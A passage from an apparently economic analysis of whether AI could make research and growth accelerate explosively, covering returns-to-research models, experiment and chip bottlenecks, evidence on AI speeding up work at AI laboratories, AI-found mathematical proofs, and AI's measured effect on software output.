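| 2 times | 1, 1, 1, 1 year | Doubles every year |
| No rise | 1, 2, 4, 8 years | Keeps slowing down |

For growth to keep accelerating, research effort and the limit on how quickly one discovery can lead to the next must both rise faster than ideas get harder to find. Past data can rule out explosive growth if they show that the returns to research are too low. High returns don't prove that it would happen, because the limit could still rise too slowly.

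The speed of AI research is partly limited by how long experiments take. A training run includes many computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit. Storing all its possible versions would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

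The other part comes from coordination, which should be easier for AI researchers because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, however, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

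There is little direct evidence on the limit to how quickly one discovery can lead to the next. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam finds that running more AI agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less on harder ones, where the gains may stop altogether. He wants more data, and his estimate for a billion agents is an extrapolation. The blog that published his essay mentions a possible counterexample. Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

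Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same deadline and the same task, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents stop helping, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools. The fixed deadline helps to separate the effect of crowding from the rising difficulty of ideas over time.

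### Infinity needs ever shorter rounds

Another limit is generation time, the time between one improvement and the next one built with its help. Engineers have to finish a better chip or AI system before it can help with the next one, but the usual equations treat progress as continuous, as if every tiny gain helped research immediately.

Ord proves that progress in separate rounds reaches infinity by a finite date only if all the rounds together take a finite amount of time and their gains add up without limit.

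Technology can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of discovery get shorter, however large the gain from each round. Suppose each round takes a year and squares the level of technology, which goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million. Technology is still finite on every date. If each round instead adds only one unit but takes half as long as the round before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and technology becomes infinite.

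The rounds also have to shrink fast enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the first thousand take 7.5 years and the first million take 14.4 years. The total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many rounds have finished.

Ord illustrates the theorem with an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. Each time computing speed doubles, the AI systems also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Speed becomes infinite after four years.

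Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 10 years | – | 537 million times |

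The minimum keeps speed from becoming infinite, and the doubling time stops shrinking in the fourth year. After that, speed would still grow exponentially, doubling every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year.

Three months is optimistic for chips. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while finding better ways to train an AI model takes months. An AI system can rewrite some of the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of the whole, and easy improvements to it would soon run out. Ord also notes that chip progress has needed more and more labour and money, which Solomonoff's example leaves out.

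If rounds have a minimum length, Ord thinks AI progress might accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, then continue at a high but steady exponential rate, and finally slow as AI approaches some upper limit. The steady phase requires each round to add the same percentage. If each round adds only the same amount, progress becomes linear and percentage growth falls.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit in a model with a fixed delay between an improvement and the successor system that benefits from it. The model has a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, that compares the extra progress each improvement causes with the rising difficulty of research. If this number is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of a small extra improvement can at most double every six months. More research brings progress closer to that limit, but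 only a shorter delay can raise the limit.

### Yearly rounds would be enough

Economic growth could be ten times faster for a decade without the rounds of discovery getting shorter. Yearly rounds that each added 20% to output would keep growth at 20% a year. Longer rounds would also work if their gains were large enough.

| Length of each round | Gain per round for 20% a year | Gain per round for 30% a year |
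|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| 1 year | 20% | 30% |
| 3.5 years | 89% | 150% |
| 10 years | 519% | 1,279% |

Something that prevents a singularity therefore may not prevent explosive growth. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, progress can be rapid even when improvements do not amplify themselves, if enough research is going on anyway.

The limit on how much research effort can be useful at once could still hold growth back. Raising growth in total factor productivity (TFP) from 1% to 10% takes at least ten times as much useful research effort from the start. If laboratories today could make use of only five times as many researchers, growth from research alone would stay below 10% until better tools raised that limit, however many AI researchers were available.

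The gains in the table also have to reach the whole economy, not just AI models.

### Crops, diseases and rockets

Physical experiments are an obvious reason to expect long rounds. Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed in their debate about how much AI could shorten them. Clancy pointed out that plants take time to grow, diseases to progress and social programmes to have an effect. Engineers have to build and launch a rocket, which may explode, before they know what to change.

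Besiroglu asked whether these delays would stay the same if AI put a thousand times as much thought into research. A company could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at almost the same time, instead of launching one, studying the failure and trying again a year later. This would waste many rockets, but if experiments were holding back the economy, people would be willing to spend much more on them.

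Economists have studied this trade-off between time and cost since the Cold War. Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) considered problems with many possible approaches, each unlikely to succeed, and showed that the right schedule can shorten the expected time to a solution. Suppose each approach takes a year to test and has a 10% chance of working. Testing one at a time takes ten years on average. Testing ten at a time takes about a year and a half and costs roughly 50% more, because some tests are unnecessary. Testing fifty at a time costs five times as much as testing one by one and still takes a year.

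Parallel tests can therefore remove most of the waiting between attempts, but not the time a single attempt takes. The example also assumes that researchers can list the approaches in advance, which they can't do if the best design for the second rocket depends on why the first one exploded.

Running competing projects in parallel may also be most efficient early in development, while they are still cheap. Earlier research into US Air Force projects reached this conclusion, and *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) built on it. By that reasoning, a rocket company might test a hundred engine designs on the ground and launch only a few.

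Crop breeding shows that a long wait between discoveries doesn't necessarily set the growth rate. Many crops have one harvest a year, so a decade allows ten rounds of breeding, which would be enough if each raised yields by 20%. But the main US crops took 55 years to double their yields, which is about 1.3% a year. The small gain from each harvest limited growth much more than the wait between harvests did. More trial fields and better predictions could raise that gain, though probably not to 20%, since a plant can turn only so much sunlight into grain.

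Besiroglu also expected AI to design more informative experiments and make others unnecessary. AI systems could learn from all earlier drug trials and predict which molecules are toxic, and detailed physical simulations could replace many tests of cars, rockets and chips. Clancy found these answers speculative. "We just don't know," he wrote, and he thought most possible paths would not lead to explosive growth.

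Simulations are most likely to help where engineers understand the physics well. They are less likely to replace trials in medicine, because researchers often run trials to learn things about the body that nobody can yet predict.

### A drug that still has to wait

Researchers found rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, with the help of AI. In September 2026 its developer, Insilico Medicine, announced that the first patient had received it in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage of testing before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

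Suppose AI could instantly complete every step of drug development before Phase 3 trials, but that final stage still took three and a half years. If each new drug depended on the final results for the one before, only two full rounds would fit into a decade. To keep pace with 20% annual growth, each round would have to make treatment 89% more productive.

However, most drugs can be tested at the same time. If companies started ten times as many trials next year, and the drugs were equally good, regulators could approve ten times as many drugs three to four years later. The length of the trials would delay the increase in approvals but not reduce it. This is the strongest point in Besiroglu's favour, although AI can't supply more patients, and companies could run out of people with the relevant disease to enrol before they ran out of ideas.

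Enrolling more patients can shorten some trials, but the number needed rises steeply. Suppose a drug's benefit builds up steadily over time. Halving the length of the trial halves the difference between treated and untreated patients, and researchers need about four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large. A trial a quarter as long would need about 16 times as many. Even then, it could miss side effects that take years to appear.

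Better predictions could save time without shortening any trial. If half of all drug candidates succeeded instead of one in ten, a company that tested them one after another would need two trials on average instead of ten, and would get an approved drug in a fifth of the time.

So far, rentosertib fits Clancy's account better, because using AI to find the drug has not removed the years of testing that follow. But it is only one drug, and the forecast assumes today's rules and methods. Part of the wait is for regulators, who could decide to work faster.

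Delays like this matter most if the decade has to start immediately. If productivity in medicine grew by 2% a year for the first three and a half years, it would have to grow by 31% a year for the remaining six and a half to match a full decade of 20% growth. If the decade can start after the first wave of trials has finished, 20% a year is enough.

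## Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Many experiments in AI software take days or weeks, with no patients to enrol or harvests to wait for. A better AI system can help with the next experiment as soon as it exists. Better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so new ideas increase the number of researchers more directly in this field than in any other.

People call this process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. Ord applies the term even when people still do almost all the work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses "full" recursive self-improvement for a model that builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks AI can't do that yet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). AI already helps build better AI, but it is much less clear whether that help makes progress accelerate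 and keep accelerating.

### More tasks, and cheaper work on each

In standard growth models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible for AI research. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

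His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on those tasks. If AI writes better code at the same cost, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

The table applies his equation to a laboratory with 100 human researchers. It uses his central value of 0.61 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

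| Tasks AI can do | AI labour (in human researchers) | Effective research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 420 |
| 50% | 9,000 | 540 |
| 90% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 6,400 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, making it ten times as efficient helps little, because people still have to do the other half. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% doesn't help if the amount of AI labour stays the same, because the laboratory only spreads the same labour over more tasks.

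Progress keeps accelerating on a fixed number of chips only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two determines the overall pace. Tadepalli measures each by its returns to research (r), which must exceed 1 for both. For capability, r applies to the most research a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour.

### Close to the threshold

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

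Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power for training.

He compares growth in AI efficiency with growth in staff at leading laboratories. Each year, AI systems have been getting about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of computing as the year before, while staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore grown only slightly faster than research effort.

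| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and AI progress exploded in 49% of them. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

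Whether progress explodes depends most on how fast efficiency improves. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Progress exploded in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency improvement and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli's figure for efficiency combines four estimates that differ widely. The computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen about threefold a year. Two studies of training costs found slightly slower progress. The fourth estimate counts only improvements that don't depend on model size, and puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 2.6-fold. Used alone, the science test would give efficiency returns of 1.36, while the fourth estimate alone would give 0.10.

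The capability estimate of returns looks safer, but it relies on a 60% figure that comes from only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than an hour lowers that figure to about 30% and the estimated returns to about 1.4. If research tasks also couldn't substitute for one another at all, the returns would fall to about 0.5.

METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and the longest one that people completed took 18.5 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could already work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure. We can therefore learn little from the tests about research projects that take months.

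Efficiency returns just above 1 would also produce a very slow explosion. The next table assumes that AI does nearly all the research, that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes nine months, which is the recent pace.

| Efficiency returns | Length of each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 times the one before | Keeps slowing down |
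| 1.07 | 4% shorter than the one before | Infinite after about 17 years |
| 2.52 | 34% shorter than the one before | Infinite after about 2 years |

### From chess engines to language models

Earlier estimates of the returns to software research fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used chess engines as its benchmark. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns for language models and computer vision (software that recognises images). Tadepalli compares their results with his own.

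| Estimate | Kind of software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

In other fields, Davidson and colleagues cite returns of 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources, and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the only one in the table whose whole range is above 1. But outsiders know little about how much research companies do on language models.

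### What counts as research effort?

Laboratories rarely publish how many hours their researchers work or how much computing they use for experiments, so outsiders mostly have to rely on total headcount, which includes sales staff and lawyers. The choice of measure can change the answer completely. The table keeps Tadepalli's figure for efficiency and changes only the measure of research effort.

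| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 23% | 4.4 |
| All staff at leading laboratories | 136% | 1.07 |
| Staff and computing for experiments | 216% | 0.8 |

Tadepalli's figures also cover different periods. His figure for staff covers the years since late 2022, while his main figure for efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. Anthropic has divided its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the overall shares.

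AI's contribution to research makes the problem worse. Tadepalli could ignore it because AI did little of the research in the years he studied. Suppose staff grows 2.4-fold in a year and AI also makes each person three times as productive. Research effort then grows about sevenfold, so efficiency would also have to grow about sevenfold for the returns to research effort to reach 1. Counting only staff would make those returns look much too high.

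### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

Tadepalli counts the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments. If a laboratory had ten times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, the researchers might make up for the shortage by choosing their experiments more carefully, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Tadepalli reports that two ways of measuring computing gave opposite answers.

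The estimate of σ based on raw computation was 2.58, which means that researchers and computing can easily replace each other. Computation had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew, as happens when a cheap input can replace an expensive one.

When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run on models as large as its best one, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is close enough to 0 to suggest that neither input can replace the other. Experiments of that size had become more expensive because the best models kept growing, but the companies still spent a growing share of their spending on them, as firms do when they can't manage without something.

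Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much computing power, but its largest model also becomes 100 times as big. Its researchers can run no more full-size experiments than before. Whether to measure their research resources by total computing power or by the number of full-size experiments they can run depends on how reliably small experiments predict what will work in a large model.

Whitfill and Wu leaned towards counting full-size experiments. If that is right, a shortage of chips would soon stop software progress from accelerating, however many AI researchers there were. But they had data on only four companies, and had to assume that each company's ratio of research to training computing never changed.

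### More code and more agents

Most figures that laboratories publish measure activity. Claude, Anthropic's AI, writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker, but this is weak evidence of faster research. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

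OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. An agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's, so this too is a measure of activity.

The number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August, is closer to a measure of output. But OpenAI's computing had also grown a lot, and more chips allow more experiments even without AI's help. Agents also succeeded at more of the tasks that researchers gave them, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than one might infer from these figures.

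### How productive do researchers feel?

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from interviews and informal polls, so they measure what people believe about their output.

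METR (2026) found much smaller effects in a separate survey. Respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged such gains in the past.

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from their own software projects. It randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. AI slowed them down, although they believed it had helped. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistaken belief is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

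A later trial with 57 programmers was inconclusive. Tadepalli notes that METR found the programmers had submitted tasks selectively and reported their time unreliably.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It measured progress with an index that combines many tests of AI models, including three unreleased Anthropic models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

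METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 if they include other laboratories' models.

The estimated speedup also depends on when the pace is assumed to have changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites earlier Anthropic figures in which progress sped up 1.86-fold if the change came with the model Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it came one model later.

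Training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doubted that they could have sustained it for so long. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range.

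Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

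A doubling in the pace of AI progress does not by itself prove that AI caused it, because progress has sped up by a similar amount before, when AI was probably contributing much less to research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Around that time, laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to more training by trial and error.

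### Ten times the work for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better software and more computing for training. If computing grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

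Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments grows no faster, then making software progress two to three times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or about four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold today, because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

Other estimates of how researchers' productivity translates into overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that researchers would need to work five times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. It contrasts this with an estimate by Anthropic, which implies they would need to work about 40 times as fast. By that estimate, even staff who were 12 times as productive would fall well short of doubling the pace.

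Even if the pace has doubled, it may not keep rising. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months, but changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more. The number of chips was growing throughout, so the data can't show whether better software alone would keep progress accelerating.

Companies or governments might also slow the loop deliberately. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to work on future ones, except for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei wants US law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would set a minimum length for each round of improvement.

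### From better software to a bigger economy

Even if AI software improved at an accelerating rate, the economy would not necessarily grow ten times as fast. Suppose efficiency doubled ten times in two years. The same chips could run about 1,000 times as many AI workers, which would make work done on computers extremely cheap. But tasks AI couldn't do, including physical work if it lacked robots, would still limit total output.

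Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. They estimate a 50% chance that better software alone would be enough to keep AI progress accelerating. Adding AI that designs better chips raises this to about 75%, and adding robots that build chip factories raises it to about 90%. These estimates are for progress in AI, not economic output, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

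Of the three loops, only the one with robots directly adds to the economy's physical capacity. Better software could help engineers design the robots and factories, but people would still have to build the first ones at today's speed.

Software could also reach its limits long before the decade ended. If returns were at the top of Tadepalli's range, it would have to reach them within about two years. Growth in the other eight years would then have to come mainly from more chips and robots, or from discoveries in other fields.

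## Do discoveries, output or market prices show an acceleration?

Mathematics is a good place to look for faster discovery outside AI itself. Mathematicians don't need patients, harvests or particle accelerators, and a computer can check a finished proof line by line. Benjamin Jones expected AI to speed up such fields enormously because nearly all of the work is thinking, and this happened in 2026.

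### Six months of proofs

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI.

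| Date in 2026 | Who | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | Unit distance conjecture (disproved) |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids |
| 6 October | OpenAI | 372 problems at once, including the Unique Games Conjecture |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Local smoothing conjecture, about waves; Exponential Time Hypothesis (disproved) |
| 20 November | Alpöge with Claude | Riemann hypothesis |

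The October release came from a list of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI's agents tried, and they solved just over 9% of them. The average solution took only as much computing as three hours of reasoning with a publicly available model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros help determine how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had written in total, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

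Mathematicians have no agreed measure of progress, but settling hundreds of old questions within weeks is almost certainly more than ten times the usual pace. A huge increase in research effort can produce such a jump at once, even if new ideas don't lead to more ideas. Progress accelerates by itself only if the new proofs make later discoveries easier or add to research effort.

### Theorems that were waiting for a proof

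Some of the proofs immediately strengthened other results. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and computer scientists have done the same with the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems.

One example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible result, and the conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee more for every network. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast algorithm for networks in which no point has more than *d* links. Its guarantee exceeds 87.8% by an amount roughly proportional to 1/*d*, and the paper proves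 that no fast algorithm can do much better.

The second half of Buhai and colleagues' result assumed the Unique Games Conjecture. Their paper appeared 16 days after OpenAI's proof, and they note in a footnote that they no longer need this assumption if the proof is correct. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean. The proof made their theorem stronger but no easier to find. AI did help them find it in another way, as they worked out the analysis of their algorithm in a long exchange with ChatGPT.

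OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture had a similar effect on a larger scale, settling four conjectures at once. A wave that starts spread around a sphere can become much more intense as it converges on the centre. The conjecture concerns how much of that increase remains after averaging over a period of time. Mathematicians already knew that local smoothing implied the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, which implied the restriction conjecture, which implied the Kakeya conjecture (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*).

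These are large gains from single proofs, but each can happen only once. They depended on a chain of implications that people had built over decades, and that chain has now been used up.

The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by contrast, creates work for later researchers. Hundreds of papers had relied on this assumption about how slow some computations must be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Computer scientists now have to reconsider how fast those computations could be, and some of that work may lead to better algorithms.

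### What people have built on them

The best-documented case of rapid follow-up is the Komlós conjecture. It concerns a set of arrows, each at most one unit long, in a space with any number of dimensions. You may reverse any of the arrows before adding them together. The conjecture is that you can always keep every coordinate of the total within some fixed limit, which is the same for any number of arrows or dimensions.

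In 1985 Joel Spencer proved a weaker version in which the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Wojciech Banaszczyk later reduced this to the square root of the logarithm, and nobody improved on his result for 27 years. In 2026 an AI system run by three researchers proved the full conjecture, drawing on recent human work on random walks.

*Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) describes the thirty days after the proof came out. Two researchers used AI to lower the limit from about 7.5 to 6.9 and then found a more general theorem that implies several other well-known results. Others found a proof that needs no advanced machinery. The original team used its AI system to produce an efficient algorithm, and someone else soon reported a faster one. Another mathematician disproved a stronger version of the conjecture.

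In this small field, the time from one result to the next fell from years to days. But all these results concern the same conjecture or its close relatives, and human breakthroughs have set off similar bursts of results. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and within about a year other mathematicians had cut that number to 246, after which the easy improvements ran out.

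A method that works on unrelated problems would be better evidence of acceleration. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to search for such methods in 38 of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Many of the proofs apply an established technique in a field where nobody seems to have tried it. Several also contain devices that look new, but Xie found no new theory comparable to the great frameworks of modern mathematics.

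Xie did find signs of results building on one another. A lemma from a paper about simple three-layer circuits has already led to a theorem about circuits with any fixed number of layers. OpenAI's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other papers from the same release. This is little evidence, but Xie was writing within weeks of the release and chose the most famous problems, whose solutions may not contain the most reusable methods.

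The local smoothing proof may contain a tool for discovery, in the sense that a microscope is one. Earlier approaches often analysed a wave at one scale and then moved to the next through a series of inequalities, each of which could lose information about how parts of the wave cancel each other out. OpenAI's model instead found a conserved quantity that tracks this interference throughout. Wang suggests that this greater precision may explain why the method succeeded. The method would be a tool for discovery if it also works on other problems.

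The earlier unit distance result was less novel. The model combined existing ideas from several fields without inventing a new technique, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. Human mathematicians improved on the result substantially within weeks.

### Proofs that nobody understands yet

People can't easily build on a proof they can't follow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was extremely hard to learn from. The Riemann proof is much harder to follow. Claude's explanation of it in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said "we just don't know what the proof is", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has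 conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

This also makes it hard to tell whether one AI proof led to another. OpenAI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis 45 days before Alpöge proved the full one, so it looks as if the second proof built on the first. But Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford thought at first glance that the second proof used "completely different ingredients". Both may instead have come from much more capable AI.

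More than 8,000 mathematicians have signed an open letter by 28 Fields medalists warning that AI companies could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that mathematicians reward solved problems only as a proxy for new understanding. If so, counting solutions greatly overstates progress.

That objection is strongest if people have to take the next step. An AI system might be able to use a quarter of a million pages that no person will ever read. OpenAI could test this by giving the same model its 372 solutions and asking it to retry the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve. If it then solved many more than it would on a second attempt without the solutions, they would have made further discoveries easier. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI has not said which problems its agents failed to solve.

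These discoveries have had little effect on the economy so far. The Riemann proof is unlikely to have immediate practical uses. Another result from October shows that computers could in principle multiply very large matrices in far fewer steps. This could be valuable because AI relies heavily on matrix multiplication, but Xie notes that the proof doesn't supply a usable algorithm.

### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

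It is easier to measure how much of AI's work turns into products in software, because programmers leave a record of each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier.

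The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

| What developers produced | Amount with AI tools (without = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Finished releases | 1.3 |

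Each stage depends on people as well as on the stage before it, because somebody has to review the code, decide what to build and prepare a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's output and this human effort at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. If writing code accounted for half the value of making software, Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.25 implies that infinitely productive coding would raise output by only 26%.

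The effect has grown with each generation of tools. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the programmer added another 20%. The effect could exceed 30%, because the data end before the models of autumn 2026, and AI that could review code and choose projects would weaken the bottleneck directly.

But people don't seem to use more software as a result. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall after mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in another. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and more apps failed to find even a modest audience.

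The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for themselves, where AI might save money without producing anything to download. Even if all software output rose by 30%, the direct gain would be around 0.6% of US output, because software makes up only about 2% of the economy.

### Nordhaus's tests

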